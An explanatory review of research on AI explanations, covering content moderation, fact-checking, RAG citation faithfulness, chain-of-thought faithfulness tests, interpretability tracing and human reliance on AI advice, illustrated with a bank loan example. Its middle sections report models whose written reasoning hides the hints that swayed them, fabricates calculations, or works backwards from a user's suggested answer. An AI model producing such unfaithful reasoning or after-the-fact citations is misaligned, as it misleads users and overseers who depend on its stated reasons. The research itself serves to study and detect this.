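*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested evaluative AI on people reporting illegal content online. They lost less accuracy when the AI was wrong than people given conventional explanations did. But evaluative AI didn't reduce excessive content removal when the AI's error was being too broad, and the median decision took 3.9 minutes instead of 3.4. These experiments are better evidence that evaluative AI makes people less likely to follow a machine's mistakes than that it improves their decisions overall.

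### When the documents are one click away

Fact-checking is a good setting for studying evidence because the evidence is often a document ordinary readers can understand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with a language model's verdict of true or false and the model's certainty as a percentage. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart and never generate the energy it took to build. The verdict was "false", with 31% certainty. Participants could click two boxes next to each verdict to read the documents the model had used.

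In the experiment, a third of the participants saw an explanation of the verdict, a third saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the rest saw only the verdict and percentage restated in a sentence. For every participant, half of the verdicts were correct, and half had a certainty above 50% and the other half below.

In an early trial, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true. People read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. This was reasonable, since someone who can judge the evidence doesn't need the AI's verdict, but it made the AI hard to study. So in the main experiment, participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, with five minutes per claim.

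| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Decisions in which people said they used the evidence | 71% | 65% | 68% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was correct | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was incorrect | 39% | 32% | 36% |

All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. Overall, participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than the AI's explanation (52%), its verdict (41%), its certainty (31%) or their own knowledge (20%). Those who had an explanation opened fewer documents, perhaps because the explanations quoted from them.

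The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's prediction, whether the prediction was right or wrong. Participants never said whether they thought a claim was true, so the experiment has no ordinary accuracy score. But if using a correct prediction and declining an incorrect one both count as good choices, people in all three groups chose well 68% to 70% of the time. This slightly understates how well they chose, because it can be sensible to do more research even when the AI turns out to be right.

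Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents kept the explanations from causing the overreliance found in earlier studies. That may be true, but every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. Participants who trusted the system less tended to say they used the evidence more, so distrust may also have led people to consult the documents.

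The researchers had removed the names of the sources so that familiar names wouldn't sway people. Many participants complained, and some tried to guess a document's reliability from its style. Some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source, which is worrying because anyone can put numbers in a document.

### Citations that came afterwards

Many language models now search for documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and cite a source for each sentence. A bank's model might write "The applicant has a history of late payment [2]", where document 2 is the payment record. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. The citation is correct if document 2 supports the sentence. It is faithful only if it is correct and document 2 helped cause the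 model to write the sentence.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and a model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then looked for a document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same answer and citation either way. Some systems post-rationalise by design, writing the answer first and then searching for sources to attach to it.

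Researchers can check whether a citation is correct by reading the document, or by having another model judge whether the document implies the sentence. Checking whether a citation is faithful, meaning that the model cited the document because it used its content, requires an experiment. Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built for answering with citations, answer real questions from Wikipedia passages. They then copied a few words from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a different passage and asked again. If the model had cited passages because it used their content, the added words shouldn't have made it cite the new passage. It did so 57% of the time for relevant passages it had not cited before, 55% for passages it had cited for some other statement, and 12% for random ones.

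Those rates probably overestimate how often citations are unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on smaller models and added a control that measured how often the model cites the passage without the copied words. For passages already cited elsewhere in the answer, counting any citation of the passage, models cited it 79% to 90% of the time with the copied words, which seemed to show unfaithful citation. But they cited it 100% of the time without the copied words, because the researchers had selected passages that the model cited.

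Adding four words to a relevant passage that the model had not cited moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% of cases on a set based on web pages. The control rate for these passages was zero. In one case, a model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of an episode of a Batman television series, the model cited the summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

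They ran the same test on three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. The agents did no better, and one did slightly worse. One would expect this if a correct answer earns the same reward whichever passage the model cites.

The test can mislead in both directions. The model might have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then put the wrong number after the sentence, so the citation is wrong even though the answer came from a document. A citation that stays the same may also be unfaithful, since the model could have already known the answer. A more direct test, which follows from a condition that Wallat and colleagues propose but didn't test, is to change the relevant information in the cited document. If the bank replaces the payment record with a clean one and the model still writes that the applicant has a history of late payment, the citation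 to the record doesn't explain where that sentence came from.

### Evidence nobody can weigh

A correct, faithful citation can still mislead if the bank leaves out opposing evidence. Suppose 5% of past defaulters and 20% of repayers had previously repaid two larger loans on time. The ratio is one quarter, so this history is 2 bits of evidence *against* default. If it is independent of late payment within each group, it exactly cancels the 2 bits from the late payment, and the applicant's risk returns to 10%. A letter that cites only the late payment would contain no false statement but would make the risk look three times as high.

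Presenting both sides helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) looked at cases where ChatGPT gave a misleading explanation of whether a claim was true. People judged 35% of the claims correctly when they read only that explanation, and 56% when they read explanations for both sides. But adding the second explanation made people less accurate when the first was right, and overall, showing both explanations worked no better than showing the retrieved passages. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people checked AI answers about as well with relevant passages as with the full document, and did so faster. When a language model told them whether the document supported the answer, they were quick but accepted too many answers.

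Passages only help people who read them. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on the links in an AI system's answers, and one in which about 7% did for health questions. Their own participants opened far more, probably because the documents were on the same page and the task was to judge the AI.

Most evidence, apart from machine-checked proofs, needs someone with the knowledge to judge it, and even experts can find a citation too convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions with and without a language model, and its help raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. When doctors judged that a source supported the model's advice, they adopted correct recommendations 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted incorrect ones only 35% of the time, down from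 92%. Either they misread some of the sources, or some sources did support wrong advice.

A loan applicant is in a weaker position than those doctors. The applicant can check whether the payment record is accurate and can point out the two repaid loans. But the strength of the evidence depends on the 40% and 10% figures, which come from the bank's own files. Even the bank can't fully verify those figures, because it never finds out how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

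## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a language model, and the model writes this about the applicant: "There is a late payment on file. Debt is also high. Together these make default fairly likely. Refuse." Researchers call the sentences before the final word a chain of thought. They seem to give the applicant what they asked for, a plain-English account of what led to the refusal, in order. Developers now train many models, known as reasoning models, to write long chains of thought before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that about a quarter treated the text as a way of interpreting the model.

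### Before the answer and after it

There is a good argument for treating a model's written reasoning as part of how it reached its answer. A language model's earlier words are part of its input, so it computes the word "Refuse" from both the loan file and the three sentences it has just written. Different sentences might have led to a different decision. Similarly, someone doing long multiplication on paper uses the carried digits to work out the answer.

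However, the loan file is still in the input, so the model may be able to get from it to "Refuse" without relying on the sentences. Even when the text helps, it may help for reasons other than its meaning. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which adding filler, such as a row of dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed. The dots carry no information, but they give the model more steps in which to calculate.

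An explanation requested after the answer is weaker evidence of how the model reached it. If the loan officer waits for the word "Refuse" and then asks why, the reply can't have contributed to the decision, because it didn't exist yet. The reply may still be accurate, but the model produces it in a new round of computation, which might not have access to what happened in the earlier one.

### Planting a hint

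Turpin, Michael and colleagues started the current line of research in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, the right answer to every example had the same letter. Barez and colleagues recount that the models often followed this pattern on the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The written reasoning argued in detail for the wrong answers and didn't mention the pattern. An essay called *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the simplest causal picture, in which the question shapes the text and only the text shapes the answer. If similar texts end in different answers depending on a pattern in the examples, something other than the text is also affecting the answer.

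Later versions of the test are more direct. A bank could run one on its own model like this:

1. Give the model a loan file and record its decision.
2. Give it the same file with a hint added, such as "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one."
3. Keep only the files where the decision switches to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the manager's opinion as something that counted.

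If adding the hint turns 40 of 100 approvals into refusals, and the written reasoning mentions the manager in 10 of those 40, the model acknowledges the hint in 25% of the changed decisions. A careful tester would also run the original files twice, since some decisions switch by chance.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran this kind of test in 2025 with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so about 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so length doesn't indicate that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

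Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 newer models with publicly available parameters, and the rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Young also used a keyword search and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought, but in only about 28.6% of the shorter answers written for the user. Someone who receives only the answer, as a loan applicant probably would, therefore reads the less informative of the two.

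A good part of the spread in faithfulness scores between models comes from the marking method. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, marked the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer in three ways. A keyword search counted 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases without a keyword match raised this to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which assessed whether the text treated the hint as a *reason* for the answer, counted 69.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4's stricter marking, with 68.3%.

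The gap was widest for hints that consisted of somebody's opinion (97.3% against 53.9%), because a model can mention an opinion while denying that it made any difference. For example, a model might write "The manager suggests refusing, but I'll look at the file myself", and then cite the late payment as its reason for refusing. If the decision flipped only when the manager's opinion was included, the stricter judge seems to have the better standard for an explanation.

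The result also depends on the kind of hint. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles, and its text acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. So a figure like "DeepSeek-R1 is 39% faithful" describes the model only with the particular hints, questions and grader used.

### Is leaving something out the same as being wrong?

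Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly classifies incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any readable account of a model leaves out most of its calculations.

In one experiment, Zaman and Srivastava had three small models try each question many times. When given a hint from "a Stanford professor", one of them, Gemma-3-4B, had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. The researchers take the rise in this chance with more attempts as a sign that the model's written reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful, since they expect the chance to stay flat for a really unfaithful model.

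This doesn't follow. Suppose a model mentions the professor in only 13% of its texts, independently each time. The chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A model that omits the hint 87% of the time would therefore produce much the same result. The applicant also gets only one letter, not 16. Extra attempts made little difference for two other kinds of hint, in which a tag or a row of black squares marked the suggested answer. Zaman and Srivastava accept that these cases look like genuine unfaithfulness.

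Their general point still holds, because omissions aren't equally bad. A letter about the scorecard that leaves out the postcode is incomplete, but the application would have been refused anyway. The hint test, however, counts only cases in which the answer changed when the hint appeared. If someone asks why the model refused a file after approving the same file without the manager's note, the answer is the note, and an explanation that omits it doesn't answer the question.

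Zaman and Srivastava have a stronger argument from a different experiment. They separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written text, and found that a hint could work through the text even when the text never mentioned it. In the loan case, the manager's note might make the model dwell on the late payment and skip the two larger loans the applicant has repaid, and that one-sided text might then lead to the refusal. The text would be a real cause of the decision, but it would not show why it was one-sided. Motivated reasoning works the same way in people.

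### Cutting and altering the text

Other tests change the chain of thought and leave the file unchanged. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced several of them in 2023. In the loan example, they work as follows.

| Test | What the tester does | What should happen if the model relies on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Stops the model after "There is a late payment on file" and asks for a decision | The decision sometimes changes |
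| Adding a mistake | Changes "Debt is also high" to "Debt is low" and lets the model continue | The decision sometimes changes |
| Filler | Replaces all the sentences with dots | The decision sometimes changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the opening, keeps its meaning and lets the model continue | The decision stays the same |

A finer version compares probabilities. If the model gives "Refuse" a probability of 0.9 with its own text and 0.3 with dots in its place, the text scores 0.6, the difference between the two.

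These tests detect written steps that don't affect the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "144 = 12 × 12" before saying that the square root of 144 is 12. The model still answers 12 when that step is deleted. They also describe models that correct a mistake without saying so. In one case, the text gave the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct length, 13, a few lines later. A reader who followed the written steps would have ended up with the wrong perimeter.

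A failed test is hard to interpret, though. A model may have several ways to reach 12, and removing one proves only that it wasn't necessary. A model that detects the planted "Debt is low", checks the file and corrects it will also fail, although most people would call that good reasoning. And as with deleted features, the edited text may affect the output simply because it is unusual.

The score also depends heavily on how much help the model needs. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* describes Lanham and colleagues' findings on one family of models, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model relied on its written reasoning more than the smaller or larger models did. Plausibly, the smallest models couldn't make good use of the steps, and the largest often didn't need them.

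Research from 2026 suggests that how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning has more to do with the task and the model's training than with its size. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the answer depends more on the text when a problem needs more computation and when the model was trained specifically for reasoning. Large models without that training tend to reach their answers without relying on the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which planted errors in the text and followed their effects, also links the causal role of the steps to the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that on easy tasks a model can go on writing long after it has settled on its answer.

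### Looking inside

The most direct check is to compare what a model writes with what it computes. Anthropic tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing which internal components influence which others. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the sum at roughly 92, while another worked out that the last digit is 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. The two paths combined to give 95. The model didn't work from right to left and carry the 1, as children learn to do at school.

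When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them. Other models also add in unusual ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by manipulating it.

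The addition case is very clear evidence against explanations requested after a model has answered. The model had already answered when the researchers asked for its method, its explanation was fluent, its answer was correct, and the method it described would have given the same answer. Barez and colleagues include the case in their evidence against chains of thought, though strictly speaking it doesn't belong there.

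Anthropic also traced some real chains of thought and found that not all of them matched the model's computation. When asked for a calculation that involved the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was taking the root of 64, and the trace contained that step. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily compute, the model wrote that it had done the calculation, but Anthropic found no sign of one in the trace. In a third case, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

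The alteration tests could be misleading for that third text. If someone changed the 0.8 to 0.6, the final answer would probably change to 3, and they might conclude that the text was faithful. It is faithful for the last step, but the problem is where the 0.8 came from.

Tracing also has serious limits. Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so the missing cosine calculation might have happened in a part the method didn't capture. Anthropic also says that it took a few hours of human effort to understand a prompt of a few dozen words, which makes the method too slow to check large numbers of loan decisions any time soon.

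### Do the tests agree?

If all these tests measured the same property, a model that improved on one should improve on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They had each of three models write several chains of thought for the same question, scored them on one test, and trained the model to prefer the best-scoring chain over the worst-scoring one. Then they looked at whether the model's scores on the other tests had risen.

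They used the four alteration tests, a test that compares the input words that influence the written reasoning with those that influence the answer, and an unlearning test. The unlearning test changes the model's parameters to make it "unlearn" the content of one written step, then checks whether its answer changes. If the answer changes, the model was relying on that knowledge.

Training on one alteration test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on the other. If the tests had nothing in common, one would expect about 36, so they overlap, but not by much. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because it teaches the model to react to any change in the text, including changes that don't matter. Training on unlearning carried over better, improving the alteration and influence scores in 47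 of 55 comparisons.

All three models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and all the questions were multiple-choice, so the exact numbers may not hold for today's large models. Sun and colleagues also point out that there is no gold standard to check these tests against, because nobody knows what the model's real reasoning was. This deeper problem applies to models of every size. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) looked for an outside check by comparing two models and predicting their ranking from how openly each mentioned influences. One of its measures clearly separated the two models but ranked them in the opposite order.

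Outsiders have rather little evidence about whether the most advanced models' written reasoning shows how they reached their answers. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each report some but measure different things, and Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety reports. An outside team led by Mayne ran the same evaluation on 18 frontier models, which probably allows a better comparison than the developers' own reports.

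### Not an explanation, or a very informative one?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought isn't enough to make a model interpretable. They say the reasoning should be sound, the answer should depend on it, and it should include everything relevant that influenced the answer. Their simple test for dependence is to replace a statement in the reasoning with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on that statement.

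Their requirement that the reasoning be sound is strange for an explanation. If a model refused the applicant because of an absurd inference from the postcode, a text that set out that inference would be faithful and very useful to an auditor. The other two requirements are reasonable, and the hint tests show that current models often fail to meet them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interprets the same kind of evidence more optimistically. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats the written reasoning as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. A model that needs the scratchpad for a task has to write some of its work there. The hints in Anthropic's tests were so easy that the models could use them without writing anything down.

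METR tested harder hints. It chose mathematics questions that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, and added a hint to the answer. Some hints were trivial and others took several steps to decipher. The questions needed a number instead of a letter, so the model couldn't guess, and a right answer meant that it had used the hint. In 21,272 runs, the hint was too hard to use without written steps. METR found only three of these runs where the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the hint.

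That result is impressive, but it uses a generous standard. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model meets METR's relaxed definition if it writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7, because it shows all the arithmetic even though it lies about where the arithmetic came from. That was enough for METR, which needed only to know whether the reasoning was visible, but an applicant whose refusal began with a note from the manager needs to know about the note. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and worried that the prompt might have made them mention the clues more often.

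METR's other finding suggests that a chain of thought can be excellent evidence of how a model reached its answer even when it is a poor explanation. METR gave a second language model the question and the first model's written output, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the first model had used a clue. The second model caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It did almost as well on the trivial clues, which the written output often failed to mention. An investigator can learn a lot from a jump in the argument or a number that appears without explanation.

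The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, and both give a loan applicant reason to doubt a model's stated reasons. Written reasoning is most likely to show how a model reached its answer when the problem requires a long derivation. A loan file with a late payment, some debt and a flagged postcode is probably simple enough for the model to decide without writing out its steps. The postcode could change the decision as easily as a professor's opinion could, while the model wrote a sensible explanation that mentioned only the debt.

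### People do it too

Psychologists ran hint tests on people long before anyone ran them on language models. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to put a weight on one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, as if by accident. Most then solved the problem within a minute. When he asked how they had thought of it, fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, and one psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

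Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson retold this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), along with experiments of their own. In one, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to what caused their choice, and give whatever cause seems plausible to them. This is very close to Anthropic's account of the schoolbook addition.

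In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed that people will even explain choices they didn't make. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting those who only reported a suspicion later. In many of the other swaps, they explained the choice without difficulty. One participant praised a woman's earrings, although the woman they had originally chosen wore none. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

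These explanations were all given afterwards, so they are closer to the addition case than to a chain of thought, whose nearest human counterpart is thinking aloud. But they show that a false account needn't be a lie, and they lend some support to Zerilli's view that we shouldn't normally hold machines to a stricter standard than people.

People's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable too, but that doesn't make a model's explanation good enough. If shoppers can't report how the position of stockings affected their choice, it makes sense to stop asking them and move the stockings around instead. Employers and courts already treat people's stated reasons with some suspicion for similar reasons, and look for patterns across many decisions. Such checks are much easier with a model. A bank can run the same loan file through its model a thousand times, with and without the manager's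 note, whereas a loan officer would probably remember the file. The bank therefore has less excuse than an employer for taking the stated reason on trust.

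## How are explanations evaluated, and which kinds help people judge better?

Explanations can be evaluated for faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness. A bank can test whether its model's explanation is faithful by rerunning a loan file with and without the manager's note, and nobody has to read the explanation for this test to work. An explanation is plausible if loan officers find it convincing, and useful if they make better decisions after reading it. Testing for faithfulness or plausibility cannot settle whether an explanation is useful.

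An explanation can meet any one of these standards and fail the other two. The letter saying that the postcode added 10 points is faithful but hard to believe, and it wouldn't help the applicant get a loan, since moving house wouldn't change the decision. The low-income letter is plausible but not faithful, and an applicant who spent a year earning more would still be refused.

An explanation that is useful but neither true nor believable is harder to imagine. For example, a bug might make the bank's explanation software print "refused because of star sign" whenever it has merged the files of two customers with the same name. The scorecard has no input for star signs, and no officer would believe the message. But officers who had seen it a few times would learn to check whose late payment was in the file, and would catch mistakes they used to miss.

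Usefulness also depends on who is deciding what. The line about the postcode doesn't help the applicant, but it could be what an auditor needs. A company may mainly want its explanations to make people trust the system. As *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out, persuading people that a decision was correct might then matter more than telling them its true cause.

Many studies simply ask people what they think of an explanation. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles on user studies, describes an earlier review in which the questionnaires mostly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. But people can be wrong about what helped them, so someone who reports that an explanation was useful is really reporting on its plausibility.

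### Tests with and without people

In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted tests of explanations into three levels, and researchers still use their scheme. In an application-grounded test, people do their normal job with the explanation, as when loan officers decide real applications. A human-grounded test uses a simpler task and usually lay people, such as online volunteers who predict a scorecard's output. A functionally-grounded test uses no people and instead calculates a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions. Deletion tests, randomisation tests and hint tests all belong to this level.

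The simpler tests are useful only if their results carry over to the real job. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an application-grounded test with fraud analysts at Feedzai, a financial start-up. The analysts judged past online purchases that the researchers already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. LIME, SHAP and a third popular method all failed to improve the analysts' decisions compared with showing them the model's score alone.

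Chen and Talwalkar also report a test in which volunteers did a simplified version of matching conference papers to reviewers. Most of the people who saw highlights from the explanation methods believed that the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score, so a questionnaire alone would have wrongly suggested that the explanations worked.

### Predicting what the system will do next

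People who understand a system should be able to predict it. A simulatability test checks whether someone who has seen an explanation can predict what the system will do. Under Zerilli's tracking condition, people should be able to predict a system's response to new inputs much better than chance, so the condition requires simulatability.

This test is unreliable if the tester leaves the explanation on the screen and asks what the program decided in that same case, because people may simply read off the answer. Suppose Ana reads that the scorecard refused an applicant "because of a late payment", and concludes that it refuses everyone who has paid late. Ben reads that it refuses anyone with both a late payment and high debt. Carl gets no explanation and knows only that the scorecard approves most people, so he always answers "approve".

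| | Correct on the explained case | Correct on the other seven kinds of applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Ana ("because of a late payment") | 1 of 1 | 5 of 7 |
| Ben ("both a late payment and high debt") | 1 of 1 | 7 of 7 |
| Carl (no explanation) | 0 of 1 | 6 of 7 |

Ana and Ben tie on the explained case, which shows only that they can both read the answer in their explanations. On the new cases, Ana does worse than Carl. Her explanation gave her a false idea of the program, so she wrongly predicts a refusal for the two late payers who have little debt. A proper test therefore uses new cases, hides the explanations while people answer, and includes a comparison group that has seen the same past decisions without explanations.

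Ben can get a perfect score by predicting every decision without knowing that the postcode is in the formula or whether the bank *should* refuse those people. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, warn that asking people to guess a model's prediction can give a misleading idea of how well they will decide with the model's help.

### The person, the AI and both together

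To find out how well people decide, researchers need at least four figures: how often people are right alone, how often the AI is right alone, how often people are right when they see the AI's recommendation, and how often they are right when they also see an explanation. The difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation.

Earlier studies often compared people who had an AI's help with people who had none, which made explanations look good. Bansal and colleagues collected figures for how the AI performed alone, and in every study it did better than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. In a study of loan defaults, on a scale where people alone scored 0 and the AI alone scored 1, people with help scored 0.68.

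People check an AI's decisions mainly to catch its mistakes, so the most informative measure is how often they are right when the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose a bank's model gives the right recommendation on 80 of 100 files. An officer who reviews all of them and accepts every recommendation is right 80% of the time but catches none of the model's 20 mistakes.

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
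|---|---|---|
| Officer accepts a right recommendation (80 files) | 72 | 76 |
| Officer rejects a wrong recommendation (20 files) | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

The total is the same, but the explanation made the officer more willing to agree with the model in general, and the officer now misses 14 of its mistakes instead of 10. Researchers have to report both rows because an officer who rejected everything would be useless despite catching all 20 mistakes.

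Bansal and colleagues found much the same pattern in an experiment with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other. On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than people alone or the AI alone. But explanations didn't significantly improve on showing how confident the AI was. The explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

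*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people decide whether to use an explanation by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit, rather than ignoring explanations out of laziness or too much trust. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, it makes sense to skip it and either trust the AI or do the task oneself. In five studies with 731 people, participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, the explanation reduced overreliance, especially when it was easier to understand. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

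This seems right, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because anyone can confirm a route by tracing it. A loan officer can't check a loan decision that way. A list of features saves the officer almost no work on a file with three facts. In a 200-page file, a pointer to the page that records the late payment might save an hour, though the officer would still have to judge how much the payment matters.

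### When the reasoning persuades

Language models have made explanations much easier to read, but this may not help people judge better. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Participants made an initial decision about each candidate, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a short version of the model's reasoning, and a third also saw a longer version.

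For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which had more weight than either of the others in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. Participants now had good reason to overrule the AI more often, and all three groups did. But those who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who saw the short version and 81.7% for the long one.

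The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group without reasoning, 16.2 in the short-reasoning group and 15.0 in the long-reasoning group. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to use less of what they knew. That probably explains part of the difference, but the reasoning groups also had less room to improve because they did slightly better on the first 20 candidates, when it made sense to rely on the AI. The agreement figures are clearer evidence. A loan officer who has met the applicant is in a similar position to these participants, and may need to overrule the AI even when its reasoning sounds very reasonable.

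Experts with a strong incentive to win don't necessarily judge explanations by the right signs either. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a quiz tournament for 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a human team gave an answer, saw two AI systems' answers, explanations and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI answer and 81.7% for the teams' final answers, so on the whole the teams used the AI very well.

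The researchers then measured 57 properties of the explanations and checked which ones predicted that an answer was correct and which predicted that a team would adopt it. The best predictors of a correct answer were whether the explanation reflected a good understanding of the question (76% accurate) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%). Adoption was easier to predict from surface signs, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%). Grounding in evidence, such as specific clues from the question, was the only property among the six best predictors of both.

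These are correlations, and an AI system that writes better explanations may also get easier questions right for other reasons. When the teams discussed what to do, they cited agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of the decisions that an observer coded, their own knowledge in 35.0%, and explanations in only 4.4%. Practice seems to have mattered more. When the two AI systems disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The hiring experiment gave people no feedback between candidates, so they couldn't learn in this way.

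An explanation can also be persuasive when it is written to defend a wrong answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026, *When AI Persuades*) gave 205 people 40 questions each, every one with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote all the explanations, varying the type of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. After reading each explanation, participants rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 7 and reported what that trust was based on.

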